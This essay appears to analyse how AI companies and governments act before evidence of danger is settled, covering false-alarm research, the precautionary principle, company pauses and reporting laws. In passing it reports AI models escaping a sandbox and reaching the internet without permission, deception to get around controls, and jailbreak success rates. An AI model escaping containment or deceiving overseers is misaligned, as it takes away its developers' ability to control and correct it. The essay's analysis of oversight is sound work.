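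Waiting is also less valuable if it teaches the decision-maker little. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land arrives whether or not anyone develops it. A company can likewise learn from laboratory trials or tests on a simulated network without putting a model into use, but it learns about some failures, such as those that appear once in a million tasks, only by using the model. Withholding the model entirely gives up that evidence, which is a reason to allow limited use that the company can stop at any time.

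According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for flexibility holds in economic models where information is worth more to a decision-maker who has more flexibility, but it can fail in models where people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. The first condition seems to be met when deciding whether to publish weights, because a test result is of little use for controlling weights that are already public.

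### False alarms in other warning systems

If the bar for acting is 9.6%, a company that acts on a 10% probability will be wrong nine times out of ten. The calculation that set the bar still justifies acting, but people may stop listening after a few false alarms. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in earthquake and tornado warnings.

An earthquake warning system detects a rupture as it begins and alerts people further away before the shaking reaches them. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning even an ideal system could give. They assumed the system instantly knows an earthquake's location and current size but can't predict its final size, since large and small earthquakes begin alike. It therefore has to wait until the rupture has grown large enough or come close enough to produce the level of shaking that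 triggers an alert.

In a simulated magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and travels south, people in San Francisco get 48 seconds of warning if they ask for an alert as soon as the warning system expects light shaking (an acceleration of 2% of gravity). They get 8 seconds if they ask for one only when it expects very strong shaking (20% of gravity). But most earthquakes that would trigger the earlier alert never grow into dangerous ones, so people who choose the extra 40 seconds also get many false alarms.

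*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) calculated whether that trade-off is worthwhile by simulating 10 million earthquakes. In the simulations, the shaking at a given place typically differed from the prediction by a factor of up to two. The table shows the results for someone who suffers damage when shaking reaches 20% of gravity, and for whom the damage costs 100 times as much as the precaution. The figures with "about" follow from the paper's formula.

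| Probability required before acting | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | about 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | about 71% |
| 5% | about 84% | 79% | 80% |

Someone who acts at a 5% chance of damage prevents almost three times as much loss as someone who acts at 50%, although four out of five of the alerts they act on are false. The difference is so large because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that were predicted to be harmless but shook the ground unusually hard. Acting only when damage is likely misses nearly three quarters of these events.

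These calculations assume that people respond to every alert, however many have been false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for evidence against this assumption by comparing casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant.

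They also found that false alarms affect casualties about as much as the length of the warning does. The weather service therefore could not save lives by warning either more or less freely. If it warned more freely, the lives saved by catching more tornadoes would be offset by deaths among people who had stopped trusting the warnings.

Other researchers have found little sign of this effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with county records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter or other protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But on average, almost nine in ten tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, so the survey is weak evidence about places where warnings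 are usually right. In an earlier national survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues review, the actual ratio did predict behaviour.

Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight on harm, because they counted deaths and injuries while the surveys relied on what people remembered doing. But they couldn't observe behaviour, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their analysis missed. A University of Washington experiment described by PreventionWeb also found that false alarms make people less willing to follow weather warnings. Yet Lim and colleagues cite the same researchers as finding that a lower false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) sums up the wider research as showing that false alarms generally don't weaken the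 response as long as people understand the basis for a warning.

False alarms can weaken responses to later warnings, and this cry-wolf effect is easy to add to the decision rule. If each false alarm does a further 2 units of damage this way, the probability needed to justify a three-month delay rises from 9.6% to 16%, which is still far below 50%.

AI companies face the same basic trade-off as tornado forecasters, since acting on weaker signs gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. However, the forecasters' false alarm rate can't be applied to AI. American forecasters issue enough tornado warnings to know that about three quarters of them are false. AI companies have faced only a handful of comparable decisions, so nobody knows how often a model is dangerous when a company puts the probability at 10%.

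People also find out quickly whether a natural disaster has happened. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, by Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, describes how Israel's warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in October 2024 and alerted more than a million people. The alert was plainly wrong, because there had been no earthquake. But if a company puts safeguards on a model and nothing bad happens, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Critics can call this a false alarm, and no one can prove them wrong.

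A family that ignores a tornado siren puts itself at risk, whereas managers who ignore an alert about an AI model mostly put other people at risk. Managers may also lose sales if they heed the alert. Studies of households could therefore underestimate how quickly managers would tire of false alarms.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Many laws and treaties use the precautionary principle instead of a calculation. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a weak version, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

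In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance at all. His objection is that regulation, inaction and every course in between create risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks without proof of safety forbids all of these options.

A strict burden of proof would, for example, rule out both releasing and withholding a model that finds software flaws, because nobody can prove either choice safe. Releasing it could help criminals break into hospitals, while withholding it could leave hospitals with flaws that their own staff might have found and fixed with the model's help.

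Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people leave out some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the harm it might prevent. They also pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind and tend to neglect how unlikely a bad outcome is. In the example, a break-in carried out with an AI model would make the news, but one that a withheld model could have prevented would look like any other break-in.

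The objection doesn't apply to the weak version, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay. We can still use the $C/L$ rule to decide which measures are worth taking. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation. He rejects only the idea that precaution can replace comparing the risks on each side.

Indur Goklany criticizes the usual reading of the precautionary principle but tries to preserve the principle itself. According to the Independent Institute's review of his book, he argues that genuine precaution has to examine the risks of technological stagnation as well as those of a new technology. This answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis, but it turns the principle into the kind of comparison Sunstein wants.

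A defender could instead limit the strong version to potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can credibly estimate. The decision-maker would then choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule gives a clear answer when one course risks an epidemic and the other only a loss of revenue, but not when withholding a model could also lead to a catastrophe, for example because a less careful developer gets ahead. Much of the disagreement in AI is about whether that worst case is realistic.

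Others defend precaution by pointing to its record. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and found that only four were false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions concerning saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

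*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that an earlier version of this work used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". This objection could change the total, because if every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, false alarms would make up almost 40% of the list instead of 5%. Neither figure measures how often precaution goes wrong in general, because the list contains only cases that someone had complained about. Even a rare false alarm can be serious. The measures against swine flu caused some deaths, which supports Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks of their own.

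### Matching the response to the strength of the sign

In practice, the company can choose among many safeguards, from closer monitoring to a complete halt, rather than the single set considered so far. Each requires its own level of confidence. With graduated responses, the company takes minor, reversible steps when signs are weak and disruptive ones only when signs are strong.

Earthquake warnings work this way. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* lists actions worth taking before anyone knows how strong an earthquake will be, such as taking cover, slowing trains and putting down hazardous chemicals. If the shaking stays weak, the trains can speed up again. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that early warnings justify one.

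The next table applies this to an invented AI company that expects a test result in three months. If the company does nothing, a dangerous model will cause a loss of 25 in that time. The company adds the steps one at a time, and each step's bar is its extra cost divided by the extra loss it prevents.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented if the model is dangerous | Act if the probability exceeds |
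|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all use closely | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Limit the model's tools and who may use it | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Suspend use until the result | 5 | 12.5 | 40% |

The company in the earlier example of a proxy test initially estimated a 20% chance that its model was dangerous. At that level, it should take the first two measures. If the model then succeeds at the proxy test, the probability rises to 38%, just below the threshold for suspension. If the model fails, the probability drops to 0.8% and the company can lift both measures.

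A company that considers the three steps only as a package would see a cost of 6.1 and a benefit of 25, so it would need to be 24% sure before acting. If it were 20% sure, it would do nothing, although the two cheaper steps would prevent half the loss. Intermediate steps therefore let a company act earlier without treating every sign as an emergency. They may also limit the cry-wolf effect, since staff are less likely to resent extra monitoring than an unnecessary shutdown. Minson and colleagues suggest that some unneeded alerts could even help by giving people practice for a real one.

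The approach depends on having time to move from one step to the next. Abilities can jump within weeks, as they did on the Zero Energy network, so a company that needs six months to improve its security can't wait for a strong sign before it starts. Preparing for a costly step may take little work, though. A company can write and rehearse a plan for suspending a model long before it has a reason to use it, which also lowers the one-off cost $F$.

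An easy step can also become an excuse for avoiding a harder one. Managers under pressure to release may respond to each stronger sign with a little more monitoring. To prevent this, a company can decide in advance which evidence triggers which step, and give someone who doesn't depend on the launch the power to enforce those decisions. It should also decide in advance which test a model must pass before the safeguards are lifted, and how often that test would have to detect a dangerous model.

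## What AI companies did before the evidence was in

AI companies have several times taken precautions before any test had shown a model to be dangerous. Usually they treat the model as past a danger threshold, and apply the matching safeguards, because they cannot rule out that it is. This is called a precautionary designation. In other cases, they have kept a finished model from the public or put off training the next one.

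### GPT-2

The first well-known case of an AI company withholding a model as a precaution came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a text for several paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. It published a version less than a tenth the size and called the decision an experiment. OpenAI had no test showing that anyone could do much harm with GPT-2, and the main sign of danger was how fluent the text was.

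OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model on 5 November. By then, a Cornell University survey had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version's text 6.72. Withholding only the largest version had therefore protected readers very little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two Brown University graduates had also published their own copy, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

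The alarm over GPT-2 was probably false. People now use AI to produce spam and propaganda in bulk, but with much stronger models. Critics of AI companies still bring the case up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* puts it first in a list of the industry's warnings and notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the research team behind GPT-2.

### Precautionary designations in biology and hacking

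Anthropic first put a model under stronger protections as a precaution on 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this but that, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule it out.

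One reason was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Opus 4 system card, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was only slightly below 2.8, and a small trial can't rule out that the true average without the model was 20%, which would make the ratio 3.2.

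Anthropic responded with filters that block dangerous questions and answers about such weapons, and with more than 100 security measures to protect the weights. The filters had fairly small drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an earlier version on another model. It cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and answers took 23.7% more computation. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had also made its security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders.

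Nobody has established whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from the same period gave novices little measurable help, which suggests that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But Anthropic's threshold was about people with some technical training, who may be able to use more of the information a model gives.

OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It had warned in June that its next models might reach that level. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It added monitors that look for dangerous biology in conversations, though these hinder biologists whose legitimate questions look suspicious. Three weeks later it gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating. Later evidence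 hasn't settled this case either. Such a rating is hard to withdraw, because ruling out the danger gets harder with each stronger model.

OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because the company couldn't rule that level out. OpenAI sent requests that looked risky to a weaker model and offered vetted security professionals fuller access. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required at this level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods.

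OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded 208 days later that Astra had reached the Critical level. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. But if it hadn't, OpenAI's models went from below High to Critical in under seven months, which would make the early preparation even more valuable.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Later that February, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. As Kaplan explained in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company had expected its danger thresholds to be clear lines, but models approached them gradually. Anthropic could not rule out that its models would help a bioterrorist, but it could not prove the danger to governments or rivals either. Kaplan thought it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors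 raced ahead.

Anthropic described the same problem when it published the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such a trial ended. Anthropic also cited slow progress by governments and protections that a single company might be unable to build, such as security against the most capable states.

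Anthropic's old promise to pause could not work well under these conditions. If the company had been required to pause whenever it could not rule out a dangerous capability, it might have had to stop on weak evidence while its rivals continued. If it had been required to pause only after the capability was proven, the pause would probably have come too late. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

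METR's Painter told TIME that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A harsher reading is that Anthropic abandoned the promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Kaplan denied giving in to market pressure. Amodei's later account partly supports him, because Anthropic was already holding back Claude Mythos that month. But Anthropic could now decide for itself when to show restraint, so outsiders had less to hold the company to.

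### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without offering it to the public. In the company's own tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to several dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before criminals had a similar tool. It also committed up to $100 million in free use.

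Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, and nobody can know how many attacks the restriction prevented. Later evidence confirmed the model's hacking ability, as Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a weakly defended network.

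OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a precaution that proved correct. OpenAI tightened its internal controls on 7 August, before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level. It confirmed that the model had done so 25 days later, and AISI announced that Astra could break into a hardened network 116 days after the controls were tightened. After the confirmation, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the version it began rolling out on 3 September refuses advanced hacking requests. As a result of these precautions, OpenAI lost some internal work in August, and its product has fewer abilities than the model itself.

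It is too early to check Anthropic's November declaration about AI-accelerated research, which relied on expectations about future models.

### Pauses after incidents or bad test results

OpenAI's pauses in August and September came after something had gone wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

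In September another model got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most powerful models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Free Press Journal reports that the company later said this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Later in September, OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

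There is little doubt that the signs behind these pauses were real, but it is harder to tell whether the company used the time to fix the problem. OpenAI had restarted its largest run by the end of August and had another escape within weeks, so the first pause evidently didn't fix enough. The cancelled launch is harder to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI can see what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December, which suggests that the cancellation set it back by only one product cycle.

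### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was slowing down even though it had not had a new incident. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could catch up. The new essay describes several measures, which some news reports treated as one.

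Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

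Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling such delays costly. The extent of the release hold is unclear because Amodei didn't identify the affected models in his statement, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

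Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from other work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests the systems needed work.

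The third measure is a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters if new models arrive quickly. Suppose a company finishes one every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for 46 of those days. With a 60-day wait, they are always one model behind, and with a 90-day wait they are two behind for half the time. The wait also gives testers time to work. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so 14 days might just be enough. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, which took 25 days from the first warning to reach its conclusion about Astra.

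Anthropic's delay can prevent harm that a pause after an incident can't. Nobody can recover stolen weights, so security work is most useful before a theft. But a company that pauses after an incident has a specific failure to fix before it resumes. Anthropic itself decides when it is satisfied enough to resume, and it has not published a test for that decision.

### Can outsiders verify a delay?

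Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the company may have finished pre-training one generation of models and be using its chips for later training, as it would have done anyway. The 14-day wait is also hard to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and hasn't promised to publish records of what the new model worked on.

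There is some outside evidence for the delay. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, the document it had to publish before selling shares, already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company down. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. Another commenter argues that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if the original date was never firm.

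Evaluators embedded in the companies could check more. According to CyberScoop, METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have people inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not delivered the full access this implies, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic could solve much of the problem by giving an evaluator the planned start date of each training run in advance, and then the computing records, because it would be much harder to falsely claim afterwards that it had delayed a run.

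Outsiders cannot observe delayed training, so they have to give it less weight than restraint they can check. For example, customers could see that they had no access to Mythos Preview, and anyone can try asking the public version of Astra to attack a network.

### Do warnings serve as marketing?

A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Tech Trenches observes that each of the AI companies' warnings in 2026 came near a product launch or a financing event. The November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had already taken Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy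 before the share sale.

Tech Trenches concedes it can't prove anyone planned the timing, and AI companies have so many launches that coincidences are easy to find. The essay lists four events at Anthropic between 22 September and 19 November: two product launches, the prospectus and the debut. A statement made on any of 48 of those 59 days would have fallen within eleven days of one of these events. The share price is also ambiguous, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy.

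A company can believe its own warning and also profit from it. What happened after a warning is a better basis for judging it than its timing. By that measure, the alarm over GPT-2 looks false, while those over Mythos Preview and Astra were about real abilities.

A pause may also be less of a sacrifice than it seems. In early September OpenAI had so little spare computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Pausing a training run frees chips for paying customers. The shortage doesn't prove that OpenAI paused for that reason, but it makes the pause weaker evidence of sacrifice.

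### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a 6- to 12-month lead. The worry is that a careful company falls behind, loses influence, and leaves the most powerful models to somebody who takes fewer precautions. Withholding GPT-2 stopped protecting anyone once others had built a copy, which is a small-scale example of the problem.

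A commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts numbers on this. If a company thinks things will go well with 80% probability if it leads, but only 60% if a rival does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This argument is about stopping altogether, and a short delay comes out differently. Suppose the extra safety work raises the company's own chance from 80% to 85%, and let $q$ be the probability that the delay costs it the lead. The delay is worthwhile if

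$$0.85(1-q) + 0.60q > 0.80,$$

which means that $q$ must be below 20%. All these numbers are guesses, and a company has an obvious motive to overrate its own 80%.

A delay to improve security may even protect a company's lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once. Rivals may also agree to delay. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Altman had already discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies. After Amodei's essay appeared the next day, Altman said OpenAI would also allow independent evaluators inside. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, also calls for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that it would keep waiting if the other refused to.

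Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it can't build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible, or how he would notice if it weren't. Thezvi also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would still say no, the danger from rivals isn't his main reason for opposing a pause.

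OpenAI's complaint that it makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards is more practical. If each company overestimates how fast the others are moving, they will all wait less than they would like. Verifiable delays would help even without a signed agreement.

### The cases compared

The last column distinguishes whether the danger was real from whether the action worked.

| Case | Sign | Action | Cost | Later evidence |
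|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Fluent text | Staged release over almost nine months | Researchers waited for the full model | Probably a false alarm; others copied the model |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Trial result close to the limit | Filters and stronger security | Some refusals and extra computing | Never settled |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Could not rule out High in biology | Monitors and filters | Some blocked legitimate questions | Never settled |
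| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule out High in hacking | Rerouted requests, vetted access | Weaker answers for some users | Never settled; a successor reached Critical |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exploits for unknown flaws | Access for selected organisations only | Part of a lead of several months | Ability confirmed; attacks prevented unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical in hacking | Internal controls, then limited access | Paused workloads, restricted product | Confirmed by OpenAI, then supported by AISI |
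| OpenAI's August pause | A model's escape | Two-week training pause, largest run held | Lost training time | Another escape in September |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unauthorised internet access | Training and evaluation paused | "Real competitive cost", by its own account | Incident real; effect of the pause unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | Launch cancelled | A lost release | Never settled |
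| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Rising capabilities, no incident | Pre-training delay, release hold, 14-day wait | At least six weeks and over 100 reassigned staff | Too early to judge |

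## What governments do before the evidence is in

Companies decide for themselves when to delay a model and how much to tell outsiders about it. A government can require delays and disclosure, but it usually knows less than the companies do, and a bad law takes longer to correct than a bad company policy. Experts therefore disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts.

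### How much evidence policy needs

Some academics want governments to use policy to produce the missing evidence. Officials could encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers from lawsuits when they probe a model for weaknesses. They also want officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

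Mandatory reporting should work well for common harms. If companies had to report every fraud in which someone used their models, officials would soon have thousands of cases to study. Rare disasters are harder, because companies can't report something that hasn't happened yet. Marginal risk also depends on what officials compare a model with. If each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than its predecessor did, each increase looks small, but after ten models the chance of success has risen from 2% to 12%. Officials can avoid this problem by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI's biology threshold uses.

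In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can serve to delay it. They cite the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for better evidence to put off action. They also say the evidence on AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. They would therefore make gathering evidence the first aim of regulation, through measures such as model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

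Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's report supports the point about disclosure. The comparison with tobacco is weaker, because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI companies often warn of the danger themselves. The history also shows only that a call for more evidence can be insincere. A legislature can't use it to determine whether a particular risk is real, and someone who collected examples of false alarms could draw the opposite lesson.

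In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can put credible probabilities on AI catastrophes, so governments shouldn't restrict AI on the strength of such estimates. They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks, whoever is behind them. In their view, restrictions on who may have powerful models concentrate power in a few companies and stop working once a model leaks or somebody else trains an equivalent.

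Building resilience is a good option for a government with weak evidence because much of the spending is useful even if the forecast was wrong. But defences take time to build, and a restriction can provide that time, which was Anthropic's aim in withholding Mythos Preview. Defence is harder in biology, since vaccinating a country takes far longer than sending out a software fix, which can be done overnight.

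Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks research alone could take decades to produce mature risk management. He therefore proposes that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products, and that governments encourage this rather than impose detailed rules or wait. He suggests that critics pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company improves it. But a company that can revise its commitments freely can also loosen them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

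### What companies must report, and when

Everyone in this dispute could accept laws that make companies hand over information, and most existing laws on advanced AI mainly do that. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Officials can therefore learn from the notice that a large model is coming before its training ends, but not what it will be able to do.

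The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign. Signatories must divide risk into tiers and describe the safeguards required for each. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

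Such a forecast gives officials time to prepare. If a company expects to reach the next hacking tier in eight months, a tester who needs five months to build a network like Zero Energy has to start within three. Officials can also compare old forecasts with what happened to learn which companies tend to be late. But a company has little to lose from a bad forecast, and may prefer a distant date if a near one would invite scrutiny. Even honest forecasts can be far off, as AISI's first estimate of the growth in hacking ability was. The code also requires companies to review their frameworks only once a year.

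The code also calls for lighter tests during development, at trigger points such as a set amount of computing power, and for a full report on each model by the time of its release. Under the code, 20 business days is a sign that testers had enough time for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which is far too few by that standard.

The EU's rules may not cover a model used only by a company's own staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't request these summaries under the state's public-records law. Each company writes its own summary, and Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its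 research "less than" twofold shows how much uncertainty a summary can leave out. The law's compute threshold also excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, probably did not count.

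New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which begin only in 2028.

| Rule | What officials receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the compute threshold | Within 2 weeks, possibly before training ends |
| EU code | Forecast of reaching a higher risk tier | In the company's framework, reviewed yearly |
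| EU code | Report on a model's risks | By release, then at least every 6 months for the most capable models |
| EU code | First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after discovery, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Every 3 months, unless the company sets another schedule |
| California SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
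| New York RAISE Act | Report of a safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | From 2028 |

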